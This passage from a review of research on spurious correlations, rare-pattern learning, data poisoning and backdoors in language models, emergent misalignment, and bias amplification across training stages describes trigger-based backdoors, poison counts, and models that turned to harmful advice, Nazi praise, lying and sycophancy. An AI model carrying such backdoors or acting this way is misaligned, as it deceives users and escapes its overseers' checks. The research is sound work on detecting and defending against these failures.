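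The procedure also requires someone to name the spurious feature in advance, which can be difficult. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, discuss models that gave harmful advice on many subjects after fine-tuning on insecure code. They argue that every training example carried a hidden feature, the persona of a malicious programmer. Nobody had thought to separate this persona from the code beforehand. In an earlier experiment that they cite, models fine-tuned on the same code presented as teaching material did not give such advice.

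Gilligan-Lee and colleagues find such a feature without naming it in advance by fine-tuning the model once and extracting the largest single component of the change in its weights. They prove that this component approximates the hidden feature if the feature affects all examples in the same way and its signal is much stronger than the task's. The approximation improves as the task becomes more varied, because a varied task spreads its changes over many components. The proof does not cover features with weak signals, so the data may still contain spurious features even if the search finds no suspicious component.

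## Testing for patterns learned from a handful of examples

A model can learn a harmful pattern from so few training examples that ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal it. Suppose 3 of 60,000 training images have a yellow square in the corner, all 3 show the same class, and the model has learned to associate the square with that class. A test set of 10,000 images from the same source will contain, on average, 0.5 images with a square. Whether the model classifies such an image correctly hardly affects its accuracy, and since the image probably shows the same class as the other 3, the association may even help the model classify it correctly.

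An investigator therefore has to add the pattern to the test images. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, use this test:

1. Choose the pattern and the class it might point to, called the target class.
2. Record the probability that the model gives the target class for each held-out image.
3. Add the pattern to each image and record the probability again.
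4. Count the share of images for which the probability rises by more than 1 divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, the threshold is 0.1.

Yang and colleagues call this share the spurious score. If the square raises the probability of "T-shirt" for a picture of trousers from 0.02 to 0.15, the picture counts toward the score, even though the model still answers "trousers". The test can therefore detect a learned pattern before the pattern changes any of the model's answers.

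A conspicuous pattern can also affect the predictions of a model that never saw it in training. The score therefore needs a baseline from models trained without the marked images. Each condition also needs several training runs, and Yang and colleagues used five.

### How few images are enough

Yang and colleagues used three standard collections of small images, each with 50,000 or 60,000 training images. They added a pattern to as few as one or as many as several thousand images of a single class. Three of the patterns were small patches, three were random noise spread over the whole image, and one resembled the digit 1.

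With the strongest noise pattern, the spurious score rose significantly between zero and three marked images in all six combinations of dataset and target class. Sometimes a single marked image in 60,000 was enough to raise it. The more a pattern changed the pixels, the higher its average score, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98 in the three datasets. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on features with stronger signals. Randomly shifting the photographs during training, which also moved the pattern, did not prevent the effect.

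Accuracy on unmarked images barely changed across all the networks, including those trained on thousands of marked images. It stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% for handwritten digits and between 87.6% and 89.3% for photographs.

Yang and colleagues also measured accuracy after adding the pattern to test images from other classes. Strong patterns lowered accuracy even in networks trained without them, and accuracy began to fall further when the training set included around 10 to 100 marked images. One to three marked images are thus enough to shift a network's probabilities, but changing many of its answers usually takes more.

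Artificial marks are unusually regular, so Yang and colleagues also tried natural contexts such as autumn scenery, dim light and grass. They removed every training image with a given context, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. If the only autumn pictures show airplanes, for example, a network might mistake a bear in autumn for an airplane. They fine-tuned a network pre-trained on a large collection of photographs and counted how often it made such mistakes. Putting back ten images had a significant effect in five of nine trials.

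This experiment is the closest of theirs to ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't compare the network with one trained from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show that pre-training made it learn the context faster. In the other experiments, larger networks didn't always learn rare patterns more easily, unlike what Sagawa and colleagues found for common spurious features.

### Why the first few examples matter most

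To explain why so few examples have an effect, Yang and colleagues analyse a linear regression that should output 1 for the target class and −1 for the other class. A share γ of the target class has the pattern. If γ is small and there is no penalty on large weights, their equations simplify to:

rise in output when the pattern is added ≈ K × γs / (2 + γs)

Here s is the squared strength of the pattern divided by the variance of the ordinary noise in the same part of the input. K is how far the average output for the target class falls short of 1 when the model has only the core feature.

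The effect grows steeply until γ is several times 2/s, then levels off near K. For a target class of 6,000 examples, the formula gives these shares of K:

| Marked examples | Strong pattern (s = 10,000) | Weak pattern (s = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 71% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 89% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 96% | 2.4% |

With the strong pattern, the first example has almost as much effect as the next 29 together. A corner that is black in all the other images has almost no noise, so s can be very large even for a small mark there.

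The size of K depends on how well the core feature predicts the label. If the core feature determines the label without any noise, K is zero and the pattern can't improve the regression's fit. If the core feature is noisy, it leaves errors that the pattern can reduce. Similarly, in gradient starvation, a feature that already explains the labels leaves little error for another feature to reduce.

Yang and colleagues call the steep rise a phase transition, although the curve is continuous. They explicitly do not claim that the analysis carries over to neural networks. It also assumes unlimited data with a fixed share of marked examples, so the counts in the table show the shape of the curve but do not predict how many images a network needs. The analysis did suggest two remedies, adding noise to the inputs and penalizing large weights, which reduced but did not eliminate the spurious score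 in their networks.

### What one photograph can reveal

A rare pattern can reveal information about a particular person in the training data. Yang and colleagues cite a classifier whose training set included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any image with a pink background. Someone with access to its output probabilities could add pink backgrounds to pictures of other people, see the probability of "Tony Blair" rise, and infer that the training set contained a photograph of him against pink.

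Yang and colleagues measured this kind of leak by training a second model to tell from a network's outputs whether an image had been in the network's training set. When marked images were rare, the second model was generally more accurate on them than on images overall. The owner of a dataset may therefore reveal the most about people whose images are unusual.

The same mechanism can harm a small group. Suppose a lender's data include only three applicants from one village, and all three failed to repay. A model may treat the village as a sign of default, much as the classifier treated the pink background as a sign of Tony Blair. The test data will contain too few villagers to compare error rates between groups. The lender can instead change other applicants' records to list this village and see whether their predicted risk rises. Yang and colleagues raised the fairness concern but did not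 measure it on data about people.

### Whether larger language models need fewer examples

Most evidence about rare patterns in language models comes from studies of data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. The planted pattern is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on data that included 100 poisoned examples associating the phrase "James Bond" with positive judgements. On 13 tasks that were not part of training, the model then classified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not suffer. Even when every poisoned example had a correct label, the error rate on negative texts mentioning James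 Bond reached 55.6%.

The 3-billion-parameter model made this mistake more than twice as often as the smallest model. The largest model's error rate was about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model's, which was already close to the maximum. But when the poisoning aimed to disrupt every kind of task, scores fell by 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 for the largest. Greater size therefore made the first kind of pattern easier to learn but not the second, which became harder.

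These models learned the pattern even when it clearly contradicted their earlier training. After 100 examples, they treated the phrase "this talentless actor" as a sign that a text was positive. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a few examples overwriting a strong prior from pre-training. They suggest that larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples, normally an advantage, also makes them learn poisoned information faster.

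Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested this idea on 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. They scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after training and fitted the change against the logarithm of its size. If the logarithms are natural, a tenfold increase in size went with these increases in the amount learned after five passes through the data:

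| Behaviour | Additional change in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year | 0.06 | 0.129 |

The first two trends are statistically significant and the third is not. In the Gemma-2 series, by contrast, larger models apparently learned less. Bowen and colleagues estimate the probability of a true reversal at 96% for harmful requests and above 99.9% for political bias, but at only 64% for insecure code. They suggest the cause may be distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The smallest Gemma-2 model may also have been unusually vulnerable, which would make the larger ones look robust by comparison.

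The general trend may arise because larger models learn any pattern from fewer examples, or because fine-tuning removes their safety training more easily. To distinguish these explanations, Bowen and colleagues propose comparing harmful with harmless behaviours, since only the first explanation predicts the same trend for both.

Fine-tuning experiments like these train every model on the same data, but larger models are usually pre-trained on more data than smaller ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. They tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor and 100 were not. Those 250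 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the amount of training text for their two smaller model sizes, which had little effect on the result. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference. This kind of backdoor can therefore be harmful even when its pattern occurs in only a millionth of the data.

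The studies do not support a simple rule that more capable models need fewer examples. With the same fine-tuning data, larger models usually learned more of the harmful behaviour, but in pre-training the number of documents needed showed no clear trend with model size. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, though further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor they tried. All of these models are much less capable than the leading models of 2026, and size is only a rough proxy for capability.

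### How far poisoning is evidence about accidents

A planted pattern is unusually easy for a model to learn because its trigger is distinctive, always goes with the same behaviour, and seldom appears anywhere else. An accidental pattern is usually less consistent. A dialect word might appear in several rejected job applications but also in some successful ones. In the earlier calculation with priors, one exception cancelled almost three confirmations. Poisoning studies therefore show how few examples can be enough, but an accidental pattern will often need more.

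Some of the experiments more closely resemble accidental bias in training data. Bowen and colleagues designed their test of political bias to represent a company that wants balanced news articles but collects a slanted set by mistake. After training on such data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score. The correctly labelled examples that Wan and colleagues used resemble an ordinary imbalance in a dataset, though the researchers had selected them for their effect. The natural contexts that Yang and colleagues used are even closer to accidental bias, and the effect was significant in only about half of the trials with those contexts.

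An accidental pattern may be harder to learn than the one trigger an attacker plants, but a large dataset contains far more accidental patterns, because many words, layouts and sources happen to go with some outcome. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Murray and colleagues which found that uneven formatting and style in training data had given leading models unintended behaviours without any attacker being involved.

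Deliberate triggers are harder to test for than accidental patterns because the investigator doesn't know what to insert. For accidental patterns, the investigator can start with features that are rare in the data and nearly always occur with one label. The test works much the same way for text. The investigator inserts the phrase into held-out prompts and compares the probability or frequency of the suspected behaviour with and without it. Souly and colleagues also tried phrases that looked similar to the trigger, to check whether a model responds to the exact phrase or to anything unusual.

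### Narrow training with broad effects

A small pattern can also spread beyond the situations in which the model learned it. The best-known example is the models mentioned earlier, which gave harmful advice after fine-tuning on insecure code. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect and call it emergent misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the models also praised Nazis and lied about facts.

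One explanation is that the training examples fit both "write insecure code" and "behave like someone who wants to cause harm", and which pattern the model learns depends on its prior. If pre-training has taught it that people who do one malicious thing tend to do others, a narrow set of examples can lead it to behave maliciously in other ways too.

The controls in the original study fit this account. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did insecure code presented as teaching material, which gives an innocent reason for the insecurity. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples did misbehave when test prompts resembled the training prompts, so the innocent reason had not fully prevented the spread.

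Betley and colleagues found similar effects, which they call "weird generalization", with harmless material. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated American bird names from an 1838 book. The model then behaved like someone from the 19th century on other subjects too. The task didn't require this, but old names and old opinions occur together in the texts a model learns from. The effect was much weaker in models with publicly available weights, so such training doesn't automatically produce it.

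In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence for the role of the prior. They recorded models' internal activity on test questions before the narrow fine-tuning, and found that they could use it to predict how aligned the answers to those questions would be afterwards. This suggests that a model's earlier training influences where the misbehaviour appears. However, the result is a correlation, and the fine-tuning process itself could still explain it.

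Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets to measure how much the effect varies (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). They tested the models for eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training data, and scored each increase as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, a behaviour that rises from 20% to 60% of answers scores 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

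| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The numbers in the names are model sizes in billions of parameters, and size shows no clear relation to the scores. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, so the bad answers caused the increase, not fine-tuning in general. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, which may explain part of its score. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the training method may have reached too little of it to have much effect. Each result comes from a single training run.

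Domingues and colleagues show that a narrow test can miss a social bias. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on their scale. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a technical task still needs to check how it treats different groups.

Some findings about emergent misalignment are fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misbehaviour almost immediately. Most of this effect turned out to depend on the length of the responses in the training data, which had acted as a spurious feature in the experiment. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again move back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

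The spread can also not appear until a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were harmful, all for fish or seafood. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when one of those questions mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, the rate stayed below 0.4% on standard questions but reached 22.3% when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as code. A test for broad effects should therefore include unrelated questions that share some of the wording, subject matter and format of the training data.

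### When clean data make a pattern stronger

Clean examples do not always dilute a harmful pattern. They made little difference in the pre-training experiments of Souly and colleagues, and in the recipe experiment they confined the misbehaviour to certain prompts. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can also make a model learn a pattern that it would otherwise hardly learn.

Clarke and colleagues' simplest experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, all with a white patch in one corner and labelled "7", and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 had the patch, the network read 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised that rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead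 lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the rise was not due to the amount of data.

In the poisoned images, the patch always appears on digits from 0 to 4, so either the patch or the digit could explain the label "7". In the clean images, the same digits appear without the patch and are not labeled "7". The patch is therefore the better explanation, and the network also labels other digits "7" when they have the patch.

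Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in the language model Qwen3-8B:

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

In the German experiment, the training examples were lists of numbers that contained no German. A copy of the model instructed to answer in German wrote the poisoned lists, and the trigger was the user name "Michael". The model learned to answer Michael in German only after the researchers added lists written for other users without the German instruction. It still answered the other users in English. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not produce the effect, and training on twenty times as many of them produced German in at most 4% of answers.

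Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a regression that has one feature for the task and one for the trigger. It predicts how much of the trait a model shows when it sees the trigger outside the training task:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to change. They act like extra examples without the trait, where a is the number containing only the task and c is the number containing only the trigger. Since c is much larger than a, a model trained only on poisoned data associates the trait with the task.

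With 5,000 poisoned examples and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 without clean data. It rises to 0.37 with 1,000 closely matched clean examples, 0.63 with 5,000 and 0.76 with 100,000. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03.

Their results are broadly consistent. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced German answers to zero, as did removing the trigger names. In the misalignment experiment, general instructions still had an effect, though a weaker one (9.7%), while mathematics problems had none (6.0%).

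The regression doesn't explain everything. One model learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, but the same model never learned to do so with a simpler training algorithm. The language experiments also used only two small models. It is unknown how common the effect is in large training runs, but it shows that a developer cannot declare a batch of data safe after testing it alone, and has to test a model trained on the full mixture.

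Clean examples in this sense lack the trigger, so they are not counterexamples and can help a model single the trigger out. In the regression, examples with the trigger but not the trait have the same effect as a larger c, which lowers L. A developer who wants to weaken a pattern therefore needs examples that contain the pattern and have the right outcome.

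## Finding the training stage at which a language model becomes more biased

A chatbot goes through several stages of training, each with its own data. After pre-training, supervised fine-tuning trains it on example requests and answers, then preference training uses pairs of answers ranked by people or other models. Many models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores their answers. A user can also put examples in the prompt, which affect the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that each training stage could amplify, preserve or weaken a bias.

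To find the stage where a bias grew, an investigator applies the same measure at every point:

1. Count how often the group and the outcome occur together in the pre-training data, in passages that resemble the test prompts.
2. Give the pre-trained model unfinished text to complete, and measure the same association in what it writes.
3. Repeat step 2 for the model after each later stage, then test it again with ordinary chat requests.
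4. Add examples to the prompt and measure once more.

If measured bias rises between two successive points in training, the model became more biased during that interval. Step 3 uses two formats because a pre-trained model often can't respond sensibly to a chat request. Unless the points are compared in a shared format, a difference caused by the prompt can look like one caused by training.

### Following one bias through the stages

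Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (*How Far Can Bias Go?*, 2024) compared the training stages of OLMo 7B, a language model with public training data. For each of 220 occupations, they measured how far the female share of gendered references was from 50%. A share of either 25% or 75% scores 0.25.

| Stage | Average | Computing and mathematics | Healthcare support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
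| Pre-trained model | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| After preference training | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The training data under-represent women in most occupations, while the final model over-represents them. Their average bias scores are the same because the measure ignores the direction of bias. The share of women at each stage would have shown the reversal.

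The rise from 0.25 to 0.35 in pre-training is also less certain than it looks. In the data, Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in sentences that mention the occupation. For the models, they kept only responses whose gendered words were all male or all female, which can exaggerate the majority. If 70% of gendered words are female and each text has three gendered words, chosen independently, 93% of the texts kept are female. Real texts tend to be about one person, so the distortion is probably much smaller. The drop at fine-tuning may be partly due to the format, because the pre-trained model completed sentences while the later models answered questions.

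*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter version of the newer OLMo 3. The model wrote 9,600 short stories about people in 15 occupations, from prompts that didn't specify gender, and another model classified each character as male or female. Compared with the pre-trained model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times as high after preference training and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning. If half of the pre-trained model's characters were female, about 76% would be female after reinforcement learning.

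The 95% intervals for these ratios overlap widely (1.72 to 3.11 for the first ratio and 2.14 to 4.62 for the last), so the evidence is much stronger for the first jump than for the later rises. Here too, the prompt format changed at the first step.

The fine-tuning data do not explain the jump. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones in those data overall, but mentions of the 15 occupations mostly referred to men. The stereotypes also persisted, since carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women. In nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered, the pre-trained model already gave women a larger share than they have in US labour statistics. Relative to those statistics, later training increased an existing skew in OLMo 3 but reversed one in the older OLMo.

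The same checkpoints give a different result when measured by how varied their stories are in content. When the prompt stated the character's gender, the pre-trained model's stories about women were slightly more varied than its stories about men. Later training made the stories about men more varied by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, and those about women by at most 0.27.

### What pre-training determines and fine-tuning brings out

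Comparing training stages shows when a bias grows, but fine-tuning may only bring out a bias that the model learned in pre-training. To separate the effects of the two stages, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped the fine-tuning data of two models. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds per combination, and tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases. One is anchoring, where a model might recommend a larger budget share if the question first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. The difference between the model's answers with and without that cue gives a score from −1 to 1.

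Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale where 0 means no separation between groups and 1 means perfect separation, grouping by pre-training scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, so even grouping by pre-training separated the models only weakly. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

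However, some of these biases were almost absent before fine-tuning. One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 with its original fine-tuning, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. After the swap, most models based on OLMo still had negative scores, and most based on T5 still had positive ones. So the bias appeared during fine-tuning, but its direction depended on the pre-trained model. Someone who only compared scores before and after fine-tuning would wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning data were the only cause.

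The experiment may understate the influence of fine-tuning because Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so pre-training data may not explain all of the difference between them.

An earlier study put more weight on the fine-tuning data. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that social biases from pre-training carry over into models for specific tasks. They found that reducing bias in the pre-trained model might not help after fine-tuning, and that curating the fine-tuning data was more promising. But pre-training still played a part, since simply changing how often words occurred together in the fine-tuning data was ineffective in pre-trained models. The emphasis may differ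 between the studies because labels for a specific task can contain the social bias directly, while general instructions rarely involve anchoring or belief bias.

Another clue to a bias's origin is whether it survives a change of wording. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked OLMo 3 to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They counted a prompt as biased if the model gave the same answer in more than 65% of 30 attempts, then put the question in 30 everyday scenarios. After supervised fine-tuning, the model chose the monarch butterfly every time when asked directly and in 93% of the scenarios. It gave 42 as a random number 73% of the time when asked directly, but in only 13% of the scenarios.

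The share of biased prompts grew from 17.8% after pre-training to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the growth came from answers that depended on the wording, which rose from 8.0% to 38.9% of prompts. Answers that stayed the same when the prompt was reworded rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%. An investigator who tests a single wording could therefore find a steep rise after pre-training that mostly disappears when they vary the wording. Most of these biases are harmless preferences, and social biases may behave differently.

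Studying the model's neurons gives similar but weaker evidence. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) located the neurons associated with social bias in OLMo 3 at eight points after pre-training, and found that their distribution across the layers barely changed. It concludes that the model largely learns this distribution in pre-training. But the location of these neurons does not show how strongly they affect the model's answers, and Gadhia and colleagues found that the answers changed a good deal.

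### Why preference training can magnify a small preference

In a common form of preference training, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers that labellers prefer. The language model is then trained to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. If there are only two possible answers, the optimal result is:

new odds of the biased answer = old odds × e^(reward advantage ÷ penalty weight)

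Suppose a model gives a biased answer with probability 0.60, or odds of 1.5. If that answer has a reward advantage of 1 and the penalty weight is 0.5, the odds increase by a factor of e², or 7.39, to 11.1. The probability rises to about 0.92.

Reward models usually treat an advantage of 1 as meaning that labellers prefer that answer 73% of the time. The language model therefore ends up giving the biased answer more often than it did before, and also more often than labellers chose it. The table shows what happens to the same model with other preferences and penalties:

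| Labellers who prefer the biased answer | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.5 | Penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 40% | 3% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 55% | 65% | 69% | 92% |
| 73% | 80% | 92% | over 99.9% |

With a weak penalty, a 55% preference has the same effect as a 73% preference with a penalty weight of 0.5. A mild preference against the biased answer can likewise almost eliminate that answer. These figures describe the optimum for a perfectly learned reward. Real training may stop well short of that optimum, and real models choose among far more than two answers.

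The gender results from the first OLMo fit this account. Thaler and colleagues found that both the preferred and the rejected answers in its preference data leaned male, but the rejected answers leaned further (an average imbalance of 20.4%, against 12.8% for the preferred ones). Preference training depends on the difference between the two, so it can push a model toward women even when both sets lean male, and nothing in the formula stops the push at an even balance. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody retrained the model with different preferences.

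*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through the training of OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, a chat model, and OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model. The chat model's preference stayed flat until preference training, then jumped. The reasoning model went through the same stages, but its preference changed little. The chat model's preference data ranked conversational answers, while the reasoning model's data contrasted outputs from a strong and a weak reasoner. The kind of comparison in the preference data therefore seems to matter more than preference training itself, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

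Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever view the user expresses, is a harmful example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some forms of it can grow after preference training, but notes that these findings often left unclear whether the reward, the optimisation method or both were responsible. In its own account, labellers' comparisons favour agreement, which produces a biased reward and then a more sycophantic model. An investigator can check each step separately by measuring how often labellers prefer the agreeing answer, how much extra reward that answer receives, and how often the model gives it before and after training.

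*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) also found that biased preference data can make a model more biased even if its better answers were not initially the biased ones.

### When the reward is right but the feature is wrong

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a bias even if the reward does not favour it. Cruz and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively when the core feature was present and negatively when it was absent. In one task, the core feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating. The reward depended only on the rating, but the two features occurred together in training, so a model could get a high reward by responding to the word instead.

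As in the supervised experiments of Lovering and colleagues, GPT-2 relied more on features that were easier to extract. It did well without any counterexamples when the core features were easiest to extract, but on three harder tasks it needed counterexamples to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data.

In the hardest task, a high share of counterexamples also made the model's reward collapse on ordinary prompts that had both features, apparently because the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Cruz and colleagues saw much smaller side effects of this kind in earlier work on supervised fine-tuning. They also left out training runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so their results describe runs that had broadly succeeded.

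This mechanism needs a different check from the one for preference training. A reward model that scores matched answers about women and men equally is probably not the source of a gender bias, but the training prompts may still contain a shortcut.

### What a model infers from examples in a prompt

A prompt with a few examples can introduce a bias that the same model doesn't show without them. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sets of 16 examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. They then tested the models on texts where the features conflicted, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both versions mostly labelled these reviews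 by sentiment rather than subject.

On natural language inference, the original version tended to rely on shallow cues such as word overlap, while the version trained to follow instructions tended to rely on meaning. The instruction training may explain the difference, but the two versions also had different pre-training data.

The most relevant test for social bias used online comments whose labels matched both the comment's toxicity and the group it mentioned, such as Muslims or Christians. Neither version clearly preferred one feature. This is not reassuring, because it means that when the two features conflicted, about half of the answers matched the group instead of the toxicity. The models may have used both features or guessed, and the scores don't show which.

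Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models with prompts. Stating the intended rule raised the instruction-trained version's agreement with the main feature from 59% to 71% on average. When the intended feature was the alternative one, such as length or punctuation, this raised agreement from 31% to only 55%. Adding examples that ruled out the wrong feature raised it to 52%, and explaining each example raised it to 64%. Prompts worked least well against a strong existing preference.

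These models are long out of date, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the test is easy to repeat on a current model. If a bias appears only when the prompt contains examples, the investigator should fix the examples before considering retraining.

### An audit that compares a model with its corpus

ClinicalBERT is BERT further pre-trained on hospital notes. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested whether the model's associations between words and demographic groups match those in the notes. The audit took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female" or "White male", and hid a word such as "agitated" or "refused". It compared the probability ClinicalBERT gave the hidden word for each group with the probability it gave for white men, then checked whether the word was also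 more or less common in the notes of patients from that group.

Of 32 statistically significant differences in the model's probabilities, 21 (65.6%) had the opposite sign to the difference in the notes. For example, "refused" occurred 15.38 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 7.75 in notes about white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Soetan calls such cases bias amplification and concludes that the model generates most of its bias itself.

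In these cases, the model reversed the difference in the notes instead of exaggerating it, so they are not amplification in the sense used so far. The model may have amplified some of the 11 differences that had the same sign as in the notes, but the audit did not compare their sizes. The 65.6% is therefore the share of differences whose direction the model reversed.

The disagreement doesn't show that the model created the associations either. BERT was trained on general text before hospital notes, and it may have kept some of the associations from that text, much as the image network that Salman and colleagues retrained on balanced faces kept its earlier bias.

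The comparison also has problems. The notes were grouped by the patient's recorded race, while the model responded to a description of race in the sentence, and such descriptions may be rare in real notes. As Soetan acknowledges, the word counts ignore context, so "the patient refused medication" and "the patient's daughter refused to leave" would both count.

Many of the counts are very small. The published rates imply that the notes contain about 2,100 words for Asian patients and 2,400 for Hispanic patients, and that no word on the list occurs more than ten times in either group's notes. For Black patients, "agitated" apparently occurred 6 times and "agreed" 7 times in about 13,000 words. One fewer occurrence of each word would reverse the sign of its difference from white patients, which would reverse the classification of four of the audit's findings. The paper also gives two conflicting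 sets of rates for "compliance", with the word more common in notes about Black patients in one set and in notes about white patients in the other.

There is better evidence that changing only the description of the patient changed ClinicalBERT's predictions. The paper lists 17 such differences that remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. To establish that the model amplified bias in the notes, an auditor would need to compare its predictions with similar sentences from the notes that contain the same descriptions, and run the same test on the original BERT.

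### Amplifier or mirror

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that bias in AI is "not merely a mirror, but an amplifier of human bias". They are responding to the view that models only reflect their training data and that cleaner data would therefore solve the problem. Their paper is a commentary based on other people's experiments.

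They cite studies in which models' outputs were more biased than the training data or than people. Only the comparison with training data tests whether a model amplifies bias in the data. OLMo's pre-training data, for example, under-represent women compared with the US workforce, so a model that copied those data exactly would appear to amplify bias if it were compared with labour statistics. One of the cited studies concerns image generators. Seshadri and colleagues showed that much of the apparent amplification in these models can come from comparing prompts with captions that don't match them.

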